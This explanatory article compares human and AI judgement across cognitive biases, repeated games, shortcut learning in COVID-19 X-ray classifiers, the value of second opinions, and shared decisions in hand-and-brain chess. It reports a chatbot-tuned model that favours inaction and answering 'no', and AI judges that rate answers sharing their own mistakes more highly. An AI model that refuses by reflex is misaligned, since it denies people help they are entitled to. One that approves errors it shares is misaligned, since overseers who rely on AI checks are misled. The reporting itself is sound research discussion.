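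Cheung and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests another origin for some biases. They compared a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text with one further trained as a chatbot. Dolan reports that the chatbot favoured inaction and answering "no", while the text-prediction version did neither. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed neither bias. The chatbot may have learned to avoid recommending action because raters preferred cautious answers. The chatbot and a person who fears blame might then both recommend doing nothing, but for different reasons.

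That result may not apply to every bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces models' cognitive biases mainly to their initial training on text, with later training playing a smaller role. A model could learn loss aversion from books and omission bias from the people who rate its answers, so researchers would need to test each bias at both stages.

### People and models in repeated games

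Repeated games can show more than single questions because players must react to what happened before. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but whatever the other does, each gains by defecting. Cooperation makes more sense when the players expect to meet again, since each can punish the other's defection later.

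Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated a 2005 experiment on people with six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In some games the players knew the number of rounds, and in others each round had a certain chance of leading to another. The table shows how often they cooperated:

| Game | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
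| No chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The near-perfect agreement in the last row is an accident of averaging, since Claude 3.5 cooperated 98.7% of the time in that game and DeepSeek-R1 0.8%. In the rows above it, people cooperated about four times as often when the chance of another round was 75% as when it was zero, while the models' rate hardly changed. The first two games are the same game in different words, and people treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often in the second. The models may have been responding to the mention of further rounds, even though the chance of one was zero.

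The researchers also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs with predictable habits. People beat both programs on average. The models beat one by 4.5 wins but lost to the other by 6.4, because many of them kept reacting to losses in the same way. Each model played each program only three times, so the exact margins are uncertain.

Newer models seem to adapt much better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 411 people who had already played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same programs, which varied in complexity. GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 won more often than people, mainly because they found the programs' patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. A smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games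 went on.

To find out how the players might be choosing, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs. It searched for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple programs for people and for all four models shared two parts. One part learned which moves had worked well, and the other used the opponent's past moves to predict the next one.

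The programs differed in how much they tracked. The program for people counted how often the opponent played each of the three moves. The Gemini programs kept separate counts for what the opponent played after rock, after paper and after scissors, which makes nine numbers, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept 27. If an opponent always follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, it plays each move a third of the time. A player who tracks only the totals won't notice the pattern, but one who keeps the nine counts can use it to win every round.

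This compares reasoning more directly than matching win rates does, because it identifies a part people and models might share and a part where they differ. But Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses, not accounts of what happens inside the players. The language model that wrote the programs had also been exposed to existing theories of human learning, so it may have put the same two parts in both groups' programs because those theories contain them. Researchers could test this by looking for the nine counts inside an open model and changing them, as others have done with chess networks.

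### A correct diagnosis from the wrong evidence

Medical images usually have a right answer, but an AI system can find it for reasons a doctor would reject. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. The networks relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as the letters marking the left or right side of an image.

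Such shortcuts were easy to learn because the training X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came largely from different sources than those of other patients. Anything that revealed an image's source, such as the style of its lettering, therefore helped predict the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

Suppose a doctor sees hazy patches in both lungs on one of these X-rays and diagnoses COVID-19, and the network gives the same answer because of the lettering. The doctor learns nothing more about the lungs from the network's answer. If another kind of pneumonia had caused the patches, the network would still give the same wrong answer. Yet on test X-rays from the original sources, both might be very accurate, and their errors might even be unrelated.

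DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing a network at another hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work there too. For example, two hospitals might both X-ray their sickest patients in bed, which changes how the image looks. A more direct test is to change the suspected cue without changing the lungs. If covering or swapping the letters on the X-ray changes the diagnosis, the network was using them.

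### What is a second opinion worth?

Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases. How likely an answer is to be right when they agree on it depends on their error consistency, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. If a is the accuracy of each and d is the share of cases where they disagree, then:

chance that an agreed answer is right = (a − d/2) / (1 − d)

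When two opinions are each right 90% of the time, agreement between them adds less accuracy the more their errors overlap. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 18% of cases, and an agreed answer is right 98.8% of the time. At an error consistency of 0.5, they disagree in 9% of cases, and an agreed answer is right 94.0% of the time. If their errors coincide completely, they never disagree, and an agreed answer is right 90% of the time, the same as either opinion alone.

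A disagreement helps only if someone can settle it. Since the two are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, and a coin toss between them would leave the overall accuracy at 90%. The next table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if they send every disagreement to a reviewer. It also includes a weaker AI system whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's:

| AI system | Agreed answers | Agreed but wrong | Disagreements | Final accuracy if the reviewer is right in 90% of disagreements | If right in 70% |
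|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, unrelated errors | 820 | 10 | 180 | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| 90% accurate, error consistency 0.5 | 910 | 55 | 90 | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| 90% accurate, identical errors | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 80% accurate, unrelated errors | 740 | 20 | 260 | 95.4% | 90.2% |

The weaker system is a better partner than a stronger one that shares half of the doctor's excess errors only if the reviewer gets more than about 79% of disagreements right. The weaker system also creates nearly three times as much work for the reviewer, and disputed cases are probably harder than average, so 90% accuracy may be optimistic.

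A doctor who sees the AI system's answer first can lose much of this benefit. Suppose their errors are initially unrelated, but the doctor adopts the system's answer in a random half of their disagreements. The doctor's own accuracy stays at 90%, because half of those changes correct an error and half introduce one. But the number of agreed errors rises from 10 to 55 per 1,000 cases, the same as with an error consistency of 0.5. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the system's.

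The figure of 98.8% is also an average over all cases, and can be misleading for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people in a screening programme are ill, and the doctor and the system are each right about 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they will both flag the same 81 ill people and 99 healthy ones. When they agree that someone is ill, they will therefore be right only 45% of the time. If the error consistency within each group is 0.5, they will be right only about 14% of the time.

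Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. If each case had four possible answers, and the two deciders made unrelated errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, they would give the same wrong answer in only about 0.3% of cases. An answer they agreed on would then be right about 99.6% of the time.

### When one AI system checks another

The same calculation applies when developers use one language model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure extends error consistency by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and by accounting for the probabilities that models give to each answer.

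Nine models judged other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and this held after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama).

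An AI judge that relies on its own knowledge will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Using a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem, because models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If that trend has continued since early 2025, agreement among several leading models is weaker evidence than their individual accuracy suggests.

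In training, too, a stronger model that learned from a weaker one's answers improved more if the two had made different mistakes to begin with. It could then combine what each had got right.

### People expect an AI system to have human strengths

To use a second opinion well, people also need to know when to trust it, and they usually have to judge this from a few earlier answers. This works fairly well with another person, because someone who can solve a physics problem can almost certainly do basic arithmetic. An AI system's abilities may not be related in the same way.

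*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of how people judge a language model from one of its answers. Participants first estimated how likely the model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change the estimate.

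People's expectations about what a model could do were sometimes wrong. A Llama 2 model solved a problem about income and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which positions three football players had swapped in one question, then failed on an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict people's revised beliefs and used it to compare eight language models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best if a user would rely on any model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but worst if the user required 99% confidence. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the smaller models, but its successes could make people too confident about questions it would get wrong.

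The differences at 99% were small, with scores between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. All eight models are also old, and current ones rarely fail at simple arithmetic. But higher accuracy doesn't by itself make the remaining errors easier for people to predict. If those errors are rare and occur where people least expect them, users may be less likely to check the answers that need checking.

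### Sharing a single decision

In the cases so far, each partner reaches a complete answer and someone compares the two. In hand-and-brain chess, two teammates make each move together. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides where to move it.

In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang paired eight players from a local club with a 1500-rated version of Maia, the program that imitates human moves. The players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and they did not know Maia's rating. Before each move, a player could choose to be the hand or the brain. Yang also recorded their eye movements and interviewed them afterwards.

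Players switched roles more often in complex positions. They often chose to be the hand in the opening or when they were unsure what to do, because Maia then narrowed their choice to one type of piece. Most ended with little trust in Maia, though the winners trusted it more. They complained that its moves did not fit their plans, that it gave no feedback, and that choosing a role every turn was tiring. Some took an unexpected move as a sign that Maia had seen something they had missed.

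With only eight players, the study can't establish how common these reactions are. It also had no human teammates or teams with a conventional engine such as Stockfish, so it can't show whether Maia's human-like play helped. Yang chose Maia partly because its mistakes resemble people's, but matching the average player's moves is different from inferring what a particular teammate intends.

Suppose the player acting as the brain says "knight", intending 1.Nf3 to prepare for castling. A partner with similar ideas will probably play it, while one with different ideas might play 1.Nc3, which is also sound but may not fit the player's plan. Different reasoning is a disadvantage here even when both partners are strong, because each has to finish what the other started and they can't discuss it.

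The same two partners might be more useful to each other if each chose a complete move and then they compared them. The player could ask why Maia chose 1.Nc3, or check both moves with an engine. If a partner that reasons differently is accurate on the cases at hand and makes its mistakes on different ones than the player does, it is more useful than a partner that agrees, provided someone has the time and knowledge to settle the disagreements. In an emergency room, where a doctor may have to act on half of a plan and trust a colleague with the rest, a predictable partner may be more useful.
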